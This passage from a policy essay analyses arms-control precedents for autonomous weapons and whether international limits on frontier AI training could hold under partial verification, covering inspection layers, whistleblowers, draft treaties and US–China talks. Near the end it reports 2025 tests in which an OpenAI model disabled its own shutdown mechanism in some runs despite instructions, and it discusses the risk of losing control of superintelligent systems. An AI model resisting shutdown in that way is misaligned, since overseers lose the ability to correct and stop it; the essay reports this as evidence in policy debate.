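The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent, because states agreed on it within the CCW before armies depended on the weapon. But the ban was narrow. France and Germany wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and Britain wanted to ban only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The American view prevailed, and lasers for rangefinding and guiding bombs remained lawful. A comparable rule on autonomous weapons would have to leave the major powers most of what they want.

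Rosert and Sauer think the campaign copied its predecessors too closely. The name "killer robots" attracts journalists, but it also sounds like science fiction and helps opponents claim that the debate is premature. The campaign's main legal argument has been that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Better technology might weaken that argument, which also implies that a machine may kill soldiers as long as it spares civilians.

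They propose putting human dignity first instead. They argue that a machine that selects a person to kill reduces that person to a data point, no matter how accurate the machine is or whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian. One objection is that a dead soldier does not care who made the decision. They reply that a death without a human decision is arbitrary, and that a society in which nobody bears the burden of killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms. Another objection is that dignity is too vague. They answer that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are also vague, yet remain central to the laws of war.

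The dignity argument is more durable than the argument about civilians, because better sensors cannot refute it. It is less clear that the argument applies only to autonomous weapons. An artillery crew that shells a map square may know nothing about the soldiers there, and few governments think this violates those soldiers' dignity. Campaigners also have little to photograph, since the injuries look the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. The argument might work better where stigma does not depend on detecting violations, such as when engineers refuse to build the weapon or officers never propose using it.

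Rosert and Sauer cite polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed letting AI control weapons in war. This opposition may not last in a real conflict. In the experiments on nuclear weapons, many people set aside a similar aversion once the banned weapon seemed more effective.

Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek doubt that a better message is enough. In *When Stigmatization Does Not Work* (2023), they argue that campaigners against autonomous weapons exaggerated the threat, or "over-securitised" it. Campaigners used images from science fiction instead of addressing the weapons' technical complexity, and linked them to weapons that people already feared. This attracted supporters and spread alarm but did not produce a ban. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest that experts should lead the discussion and seek the minimum agreement that all sides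 can accept.

Solovyeva and Hynek's criticism explains why opponents found the campaign easy to dismiss, but the lack of a treaty does not prove that the message was at fault. The United States and Russia have military reasons to resist new rules and might have resisted them whatever the campaigners said. The campaign has also gained many more government supporters since Solovyeva and Hynek wrote. It has put the subject on the agenda but has failed at the harder task of restraining the main military powers.

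### Practice may settle the matter first

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that norms come from how armed forces develop and use weapons, as well as from campaigns and conferences. If crews routinely approve a computer's suggestions within seconds, that becomes the normal amount of human control, and officers may come to see it as appropriate even though nobody debated it. The Patriot crews of 2003 already worked this way.

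Military use of autonomy in weapons has advanced quickly. After the talks of December 2021, the German magazine Stern reported in *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* that experts believed humans still made the final decision to attack on the battlefield. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is campaigning for a treaty, called autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. A Reuters report in ThePrint is more cautious, describing AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. But even the use of semi-autonomous weapons makes it harder to present a ban as covering something soldiers have never used.

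Militaries have strong reasons to want autonomous weapons, which can keep working when jamming cuts their link to the operator and can react faster than a human. In the compliance condition, these advantages raise g, the gain from cheating, while routine use reduces k, the reluctance that would restrain officials even in secret. Military practice can also lead to stricter standards, since commanders dislike weapons that might hit their own troops. That concern gives an army good reason to test a weapon carefully, but little reason to spare enemy soldiers from attack by machines.

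### What governments have agreed

In 2023 the CCW parties asked their expert group to write the "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. Support for formal negotiations grew as the group drafted the text. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 such countries, 70 of them CCW parties. Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point, a third of all states, would be about 64.

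The text became weaker at the same time. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final version no longer covers the design and development of weapons, drops ethical considerations, and refers only to the laws of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. These changes are nearly the opposite of what Rosert and Sauer had recommended. The text still affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control.

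At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 states favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

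Early on 21 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would spend two more years on an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", as Julien Thöni, the conference president, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group may now draft an instrument, but the states that have most often resisted a binding one can still block it in 2028.

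The opponents are isolated in UN General Assembly votes. In 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the 2025 vote as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. By then the United States had joined the opponents. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that, according to the ICRC, calls for negotiating an instrument.

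The number of supporters has therefore hardly changed since 2023, though they are now asking for more. A non-binding resolution is also easy to support. Many of the 163 supporters have no autonomous weapons to give up, while most of the governments that oppose or abstain have large armed forces or active arms industries.

Governments have also discussed military AI at a separate series of summits, where each can choose whether to endorse a non-binding text. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first text in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the next one in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Reuters, and neither the United States nor China did. The summits have no consensus rule and impose no legal obligation, but that was evidently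 not enough to keep the major powers involved.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The major powers have found it easier to promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

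Nobody can verify these promises, because no nuclear power would let foreigners inspect its command system. They are still plausible, because few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake or to take the decision away from them. A government is most tempted to automate retaliation when it fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they gave an order. David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) how Soviet officials considered a fully automatic retaliation system but chose one that left the last decision to officers in a bunker.

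A promise of human control over the launch decision may cover little of what comes before it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning is formally in control, much as the Patriot operators were. In 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems by 118 votes to 9. The UN summary of the session lists France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents. France had made the 2022 pledge, so opposing the resolution does not necessarily mean opposing human control. The opposition does suggest that nuclear powers prefer to define the commitment themselves.

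### A treaty among willing states

Supporters of a binding treaty could stop waiting for consensus in the CCW and negotiate elsewhere. Campaigners proposed this after the previous review conference failed in 2021. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, called for a legal response like those that produced the landmine and cluster-munition treaties, which were both negotiated outside the CCW. The states that supported a landmine ban needed only a two-thirds majority to settle disputed points, and they finished in 14 months. Supporters could also use the General Assembly, as states did in 2017 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that ban.

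Rosert and Sauer preferred to challenge the consensus rule inside the CCW and take decisions by majority vote. This would keep the major military powers in the negotiations. But a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so outvoting Russia or the United States would not bind them, and they might well refuse to recognise the vote. In practice, the result may differ little from a separate treaty.

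About 100 willing states would be enough for a treaty. It could restrain exporters and arms manufacturers in member states, and make it awkward for members to join operations with allies that use the banned weapons. It might also influence states outside the treaty, as the landmine treaty has to some extent. Campaigners against landmines could cite studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, but it would be much harder to persuade Ukraine that it does not need drones that resist jamming, especially if Russia stayed outside the treaty. The recent withdrawals from the landmine and cluster-munition bans show that members may leave when a dangerous neighbour has not joined.

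Such a treaty would therefore be unlikely to change conduct in today's wars. It would be valuable for slowing the spread of the weapons to other countries and setting a standard that armies might adopt later. Waiting until 2028 gives the CCW a chance to include the states that matter most, but it also gives those states two more years to make their present practice seem normal. Waiting makes sense only if the treaty's supporters are prepared to act without consensus afterward.

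### Is "human control" a clear enough line?

The phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced, has helped keep the coalition together. Most governments say they accept some version of it. The December 2025 draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which largely leaves each army to decide what is appropriate. One government may think an operator must approve each target, while another may think a commander exercises control by choosing an area and switching the weapon on.

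Human control makes a poor focal point because it is a matter of degree, as explosive yield was in the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The draft lists ways to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks, but sets no figures. Rosert and Sauer are right that vague principles can still guide conduct, because officers and courts gradually give them meaning. But that takes time, and Bode and Huelss's argument suggests that the armies using the weapons now would supply much of that meaning.

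The nuclear promise sets a clearer limit because it concerns one exceptional decision. For other weapons, the ICRC has proposed a more recognisable limit. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The proposal would also restrict autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Autonomous weapons could not target a bus carrying soldiers, because it might be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon struck.

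Under those two rules, a machine could select a tank as its target but not a person on foot. An officer could remember this distinction, and an outsider could often see what a weapon had hit. Compliance would be only partly verifiable, because investigators would still need to show that no human had chosen the target, but they would not have to argue about how much human control was enough. The draft that went to the experts in August 2026 contained neither rule, and any state that wants to use autonomous drones against infantry has a strong reason to keep them out.

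## Could limits on frontier AI hold if only partly verified?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train them by running huge calculations, often on thousands of specialised chips for several months. The resulting model is a computer file that its owner can copy and run elsewhere. No treaty limits this work. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, but although some of the conduct they want to stop is easy to see, some leaves hardly any trace.

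### What outsiders could notice

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence agencies could probably also locate a smaller one with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

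Advanced chips also come from very few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, although China is building its own supply chain.

Research leaves much less evidence. A few people with ordinary computers may find a better training method, which others can then use to reach the same result with fewer chips. Developers may also spread a large calculation over several sites so that no single site looks suspicious. The use of an existing model is also hard to check, because harmless and dangerous work can run on the same chips.

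Models trained with more computation are usually more capable, so a limit on training compute, the computation used to train a model, limits capability indirectly. Daley points out that some recent models gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer, without a new training run. He still thinks training compute is sensible to monitor for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and can produce evidence before the model is finished.

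### Six layers of verification

The most detailed study of how to check such limits is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research institute. The researchers describe four tasks for inspectors: confirming that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle accomplish all four tasks.

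| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; each side may distrust the other's suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record signs such as power use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; small violations can hide in the margin of error |
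| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, because whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and have precedents. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They based these judgements on published research and 18 expert interviews, and their paper had not gone through formal peer review.

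Several weak layers of verification can add up to a strong check. If three independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 78 per cent of the time. But a cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If a regime detects 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheat who builds a hidden data centre has an 80 per cent chance of escaping detection.

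The study covers only cases where thousands of chips run for months, which excludes much of what a strict treaty would forbid, including most research. It also leaves open whether the rule is a good one, since a state could fully comply with a limit that makes no one safer.

### A draft treaty built around verification

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Some well-known 2025 models already exceeded the upper limit, including China's DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴. Members would have to put any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous access to these facilities until remote monitoring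 became secure enough to replace them.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips would need a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. On the same assumptions, 100 chips would reach the upper limit in about four months and 1,000 chips in 12 days. They say groups of these sizes are, or may be, difficult to find. Members could therefore be fairly sure that nobody was secretly training a model thousands of times over the limit, but much less sure about one just over it. Partly for this reason, and because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, Scher and colleagues set the limit low enough that one small breach would probably not be a disaster.

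Under the draft, members could request inspections of suspicious sites, and the accused state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to send them. Scher and colleagues model this on the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless that treaty's council stops them. But an inspection under the draft needs a consensus of its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The two governments would also run their own verification efforts, which no one could veto, but these would not get inspectors into a locked building.

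The draft also provides for much harsher penalties than earlier treaties. If sanctions and other pressure failed, or in an emergency, a member with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it or bomb the data centre. That might deter cheating, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous, because the result could be an attack rather than just the end of an agreement.

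### Banning research that nobody can see

A limit on training runs would weaken each year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²². The 16 unmonitored chips that would need two years to train it today could then do so in nine days.

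The draft therefore bans research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or make training much cheaper. It also bans work on more efficient chips and on training methods designed to avoid monitoring. Medical, industrial and other specialised AI would remain legal. An international body would set the boundary and could move it.

To check the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would also look at the methods used in permitted training runs, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. But that check works only if the researchers use their discovery in a monitored facility.

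Scher and colleagues admit that a small group working on a different approach to AI might need only common hardware and could escape notice. Their proposal combines two older kinds of treaty. The limits on chips resemble the 1963 test ban, which covered tests that other countries could detect from a distance. The ban on research resembles the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), because the parties would forbid work they could not reliably detect.

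That combination is defensible if secret research is slow. Banned researchers could not publish, recruit openly or test their ideas on a large cluster, so a ban that missed many small teams could still slow the field. But the draft also raises concerns about sudden advances. It cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress. If a ban stopped most research but missed one discovery of that size, there would be little warning that the limits on chips had become too loose.

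### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can reveal too much applies strongly to AI. The same data centre may train commercial models, analyse intelligence and support the armed forces. To check one training run, an inspector may want to know how many chips there are, how they connect and how busy they are. A rival could use those facts to estimate how quickly the inspected country could expand its computing power in a crisis.

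Daley adds that AI makes this problem worse over time. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also reveal a company's development schedule, and an observer can store the data and analyse it again years later with better software. The inspected state therefore also has to consider what its rival might learn from the data later.

He describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides. The missing data increase doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring instruments can speed up this loop, so they may leave fewer agreements that both sides would accept.

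The argument is plausible but untested, because no such agreement exists. Its strength depends on whether engineers can separate proof of compliance from the other information in the data. Cryptographic methods might let a chip prove that it stayed within a limit without revealing what it was computing. If these methods worked against a hostile government, they would remove the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's model. Daley regards that as conjecture so far. He wants designers to specify what each device could reveal, test how much it leaks, and let the inspected state see what happened to its data.

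Daley also starts with a more modest agreement than Scher and colleagues do. His example requires the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size before they begin and let the other monitor them, without capping what either may build. Each would get advance warning of the other's large runs. He argues that this could suit two rivals who each doubt that a lead would last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to join, since warning would only help its rival catch up.

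### If one secret project could bring a lasting lead

The compliance condition assumes that a cheat caught late still suffers for it, which may not be true for AI. A government that secretly built a far more capable system might gain enough economic or military power to ignore sanctions, and the victims could not undo what it had learned. Daley calls it "information, not a warning" when a forbidden run is detected only after someone has trained and copied the model.

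Suppose that a secret project is worth W if it succeeds, and that nobody can punish a state that has succeeded. Let P be the chance that others discover the project before it is finished, and C the penalty if they do. Ignoring the short delay before the penalty, a state complies when

(1 − P)W ≤ k + PC

As before, k is the reluctance that restrains officials even in secret. With the earlier values, k is 0.3 and the total penalty C is 20, of which 10 is for the collapse of the agreement and 10 for disgrace. If disgrace is the only penalty, C is 10.

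| Chance of discovery in time | Largest prize the agreement survives | The same if disgrace is the only penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| 80% | 81.5 | 41.5 |
| 90% | 183 | 93 |

A permanent lead worth 10 a year has a present value of 100 if δ is 0.9. To deter a state from trying for it, the other states need an 83 per cent chance of discovering the project in time, or 91 per cent if they can threaten only disgrace. Deterring a state from building a weapon worth only 0.5 to it takes about a 1 per cent chance of discovery. The BWC is therefore a poor precedent for an unverified limit on frontier AI. Most states had little use for biological weapons, and even less for ones they had to hide. A secretly trained AI model could do research or break into computers for its owner without anyone else knowing it existed.

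The last column of the table is close to the situation in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training compute, and cautiously assumes that they cannot shut down each other's data centres. The main reason to comply would then be that a violation would damage a state's reputation. But Finke adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and that it is uncertain whether they will. If successful cheating left a state no longer needing its trading partners, the prospect of a bad reputation would no longer deter it.

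Finke mainly discusses how such an agreement should end. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which include the BWC and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has done its job. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for allowing more training, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A legal way to leave could make secret cheating less attractive, but four months gives the remaining members little time to respond if a lead is likely to last.

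All of this depends on how large and lasting the lead would be. If rivals could copy a new system within months, W would be small and ordinary deterrence might be enough. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which does not suggest that past leads have been decisive. But Scher and colleagues worry that AI systems could take over AI research and improve themselves so quickly that a lead of a few months would be decisive. No one can reliably predict whether that will happen.

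### If the system endangers its builder

A government has much less reason to cheat if it believes success could destroy it. Scher and colleagues argue that no one knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what its owners want, and that building one could lead to human extinction. On this view the race is "lose-lose", and a government would not really gain by cheating.

Let x be the chance that the secret project ends in catastrophe, D the harm to the state that built it, and W the value of the lead it would otherwise gain. The project has a negative expected value when D/W is greater than (1 − x)/x. If x is 10 per cent, which Scher and colleagues say is many experts' estimate of the risk of extinction, the catastrophe has to be more than nine times as bad as the lead is good, and most people would say that extinction is. If officials put the chance at 1 per cent, the ratio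 rises to 99, and a government that also fears defeat by a rival might not think the catastrophe is that much worse.

The argument is weaker if officials think their own engineers are more careful than the other side's, so that x is lower at home. It is also weaker if they expect the rival to build the system whatever they do, because holding back would not spare them the danger. The situation then resembles the Stag Hunt, and partial verification is much more useful than in a contest for a decisive advantage, because it only has to give each government enough confidence in the other.

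Such limits would then depend on what leaders believe. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expect this to change as leaders learn more about the risks. Fear alone may not be enough. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but according to Scher and colleagues he has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him.

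### Could stigma do some of the work?

Stigma has helped most where people could see a simple line, as with "no gas". "No superintelligence" is less clear because nobody can be sure that a system is superintelligent until someone has built it. Inspectors could measure only numerical limits, and a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations differs from a lawful one only in degree. The old 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had the same weakness. A limit on operations has a further problem. As methods improve, the same number of operations can produce a more capable system each year, so the body in charge might have to change the limit.

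Revulsion at AI is also weak. Gas was already notorious when states banned it in 1925, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI for ordinary work and the worst predicted harms have not happened. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Campaigners can try to attach the stigma to superintelligence alone. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until it has strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. The statement is a sign of concern, but it does not show that governments would shun a country that went ahead.

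Stigma would probably work best on scientists, because the work needs their rare skills. Scher and colleagues think that most researchers want to obey the law and keep respectable jobs, so putting dangerous research outside accepted norms would deter many of them. In July 2026 employees published a letter of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". Insiders matter more than other signatories because they can refuse to build a system or report a secret one. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". But people with such fears often keep working on the technology, as Wang does.

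Detecting secret projects could depend heavily on insiders. As a rough calculation, if 500 people know about a project and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of exposing it, the chance that it is exposed within a year is 99 per cent. With 20 people, the chance is 18 per cent. On these figures, insiders would probably expose a large training project within a year, but not a small research team.

The Soviet biological programme suggests that 1 per cent may be far too high for a closed state. The programme had up to 60,000 staff and ran for 14 years under the BWC before Pasechnik defected, which works out to roughly one decisive leak per million person-years, though many of those people knew only a small part of the programme. At that rate, a project of 500 people would have well under a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers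 and their families, which should help, but only if they can leave the country.

Voluntary promises rely even more on reputation. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that abandoned it would mainly risk embarrassment. Employees and journalists can still hold a company to a public promise, but the promise does little to reassure a foreign government, which has no right to check whether the company is keeping it.

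### Would China cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and the physicist Michael Hochberg apply her wider case against arms control, discussed earlier, to AI. They argue that Beijing favours international rules because it "intends to cheat". American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and to deny China and other adversaries chips, software and access to data centres abroad.

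Their case rests on China's record in trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties, not on direct evidence of China's intentions. Scher and colleagues would accept much of the suspicion. They expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject any plan that relies on states handing over chips voluntarily. If a government plans to cheat, that is a reason to insist on inspections, and it rules out an agreement only if inspections cannot work.

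Dodge and Hochberg say that limits on frontier AI cannot hold if they are only partly verified. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email, and nothing would show that its use had changed. They therefore call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon to count and cap. (According to a footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of this part of the article, and they edited it.) The objection is strong against rules on how people use AI but weaker against limits on large training runs, where inspectors would count chips and computation.

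Their own policy also relies on chips being scarce and traceable. If the United States can keep advanced chips out of China, inspectors should have some chance of tracking them under a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg reply, in effect, that export controls already leak, and cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips. But such leaks are a problem for export controls as well as for a treaty. They also cite estimates that America's hold over the supply chain will last only five to ten years, which leaves open what would restrain China afterwards.

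Another reply is that the systems themselves are dangerous. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests from 2025 in which an OpenAI model disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 7 out of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. If the main danger is losing control of the technology, an American lead does not remove that danger, and faster development may increase it.

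Their strongest point is that a ban on research would depend on employees, journalists and courts to expose violations, and these are much freer in the United States than in China. An agreement limited to large data centres would depend on them less, so the United States could reasonably accept a limit on training runs while refusing a similar limit on research.

### How far do nuclear comparisons help?

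Supporters of AI treaties borrow heavily from nuclear arms control. Scher and colleagues compare monitored data centres with the civilian nuclear plants that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects. In both cases, a state may use dangerous technology if it accepts supervision. The agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. They also cite the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors stayed outside a factory and checked the vehicles that left it.

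The comparison with the missile factory fails because a missile has to leave by road or rail, whereas a trained model can leave through a cable or on a small disk. Hiding one model also gives a state more than hiding one missile, since it can run as many copies of the model as it has chips for. Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson from civilian nuclear power, pointing out that some of the technology and trained people that spread under President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme ended up in weapons programmes.

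Daley accepts the comparison with nuclear arms control for methods but not for strategy. Negotiators can learn from nuclear history about instruments, secrecy and how governments decide what level of doubt to accept. But some nuclear agreements rested on a rough balance in which each side could destroy the other, so neither expected to win by racing ahead. If countries think the leader in AI could win outright, they lack that reason for restraint.

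### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but not about limits. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

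President Xi called for joint efforts to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control when he met President Trump on 19 November, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

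The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The reported agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what companies may build. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

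The warning channel is the closest of these steps to the reciprocal warning Daley has in mind. But each government would decide what to report, and it may prefer to hide an incident serious enough to report. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding when both sides want to avoid one.

Competition over chips continued throughout. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it may still buy while it tries to develop its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If China catches up, far more of the world's AI chips would come from factories that only China can monitor, and foreign inspectors would lose one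 of their best sources of evidence.

Some of the technical work could begin without a treaty, as the joint seismic research on nuclear tests did. Daley suggests much shorter cycles of testing for AI, in which chip makers, laboratories and government agencies would find out what monitoring devices can detect and what information they leak. The planned exchange on testing AI models could lead to this work if the two governments agreed to test monitoring equipment too. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
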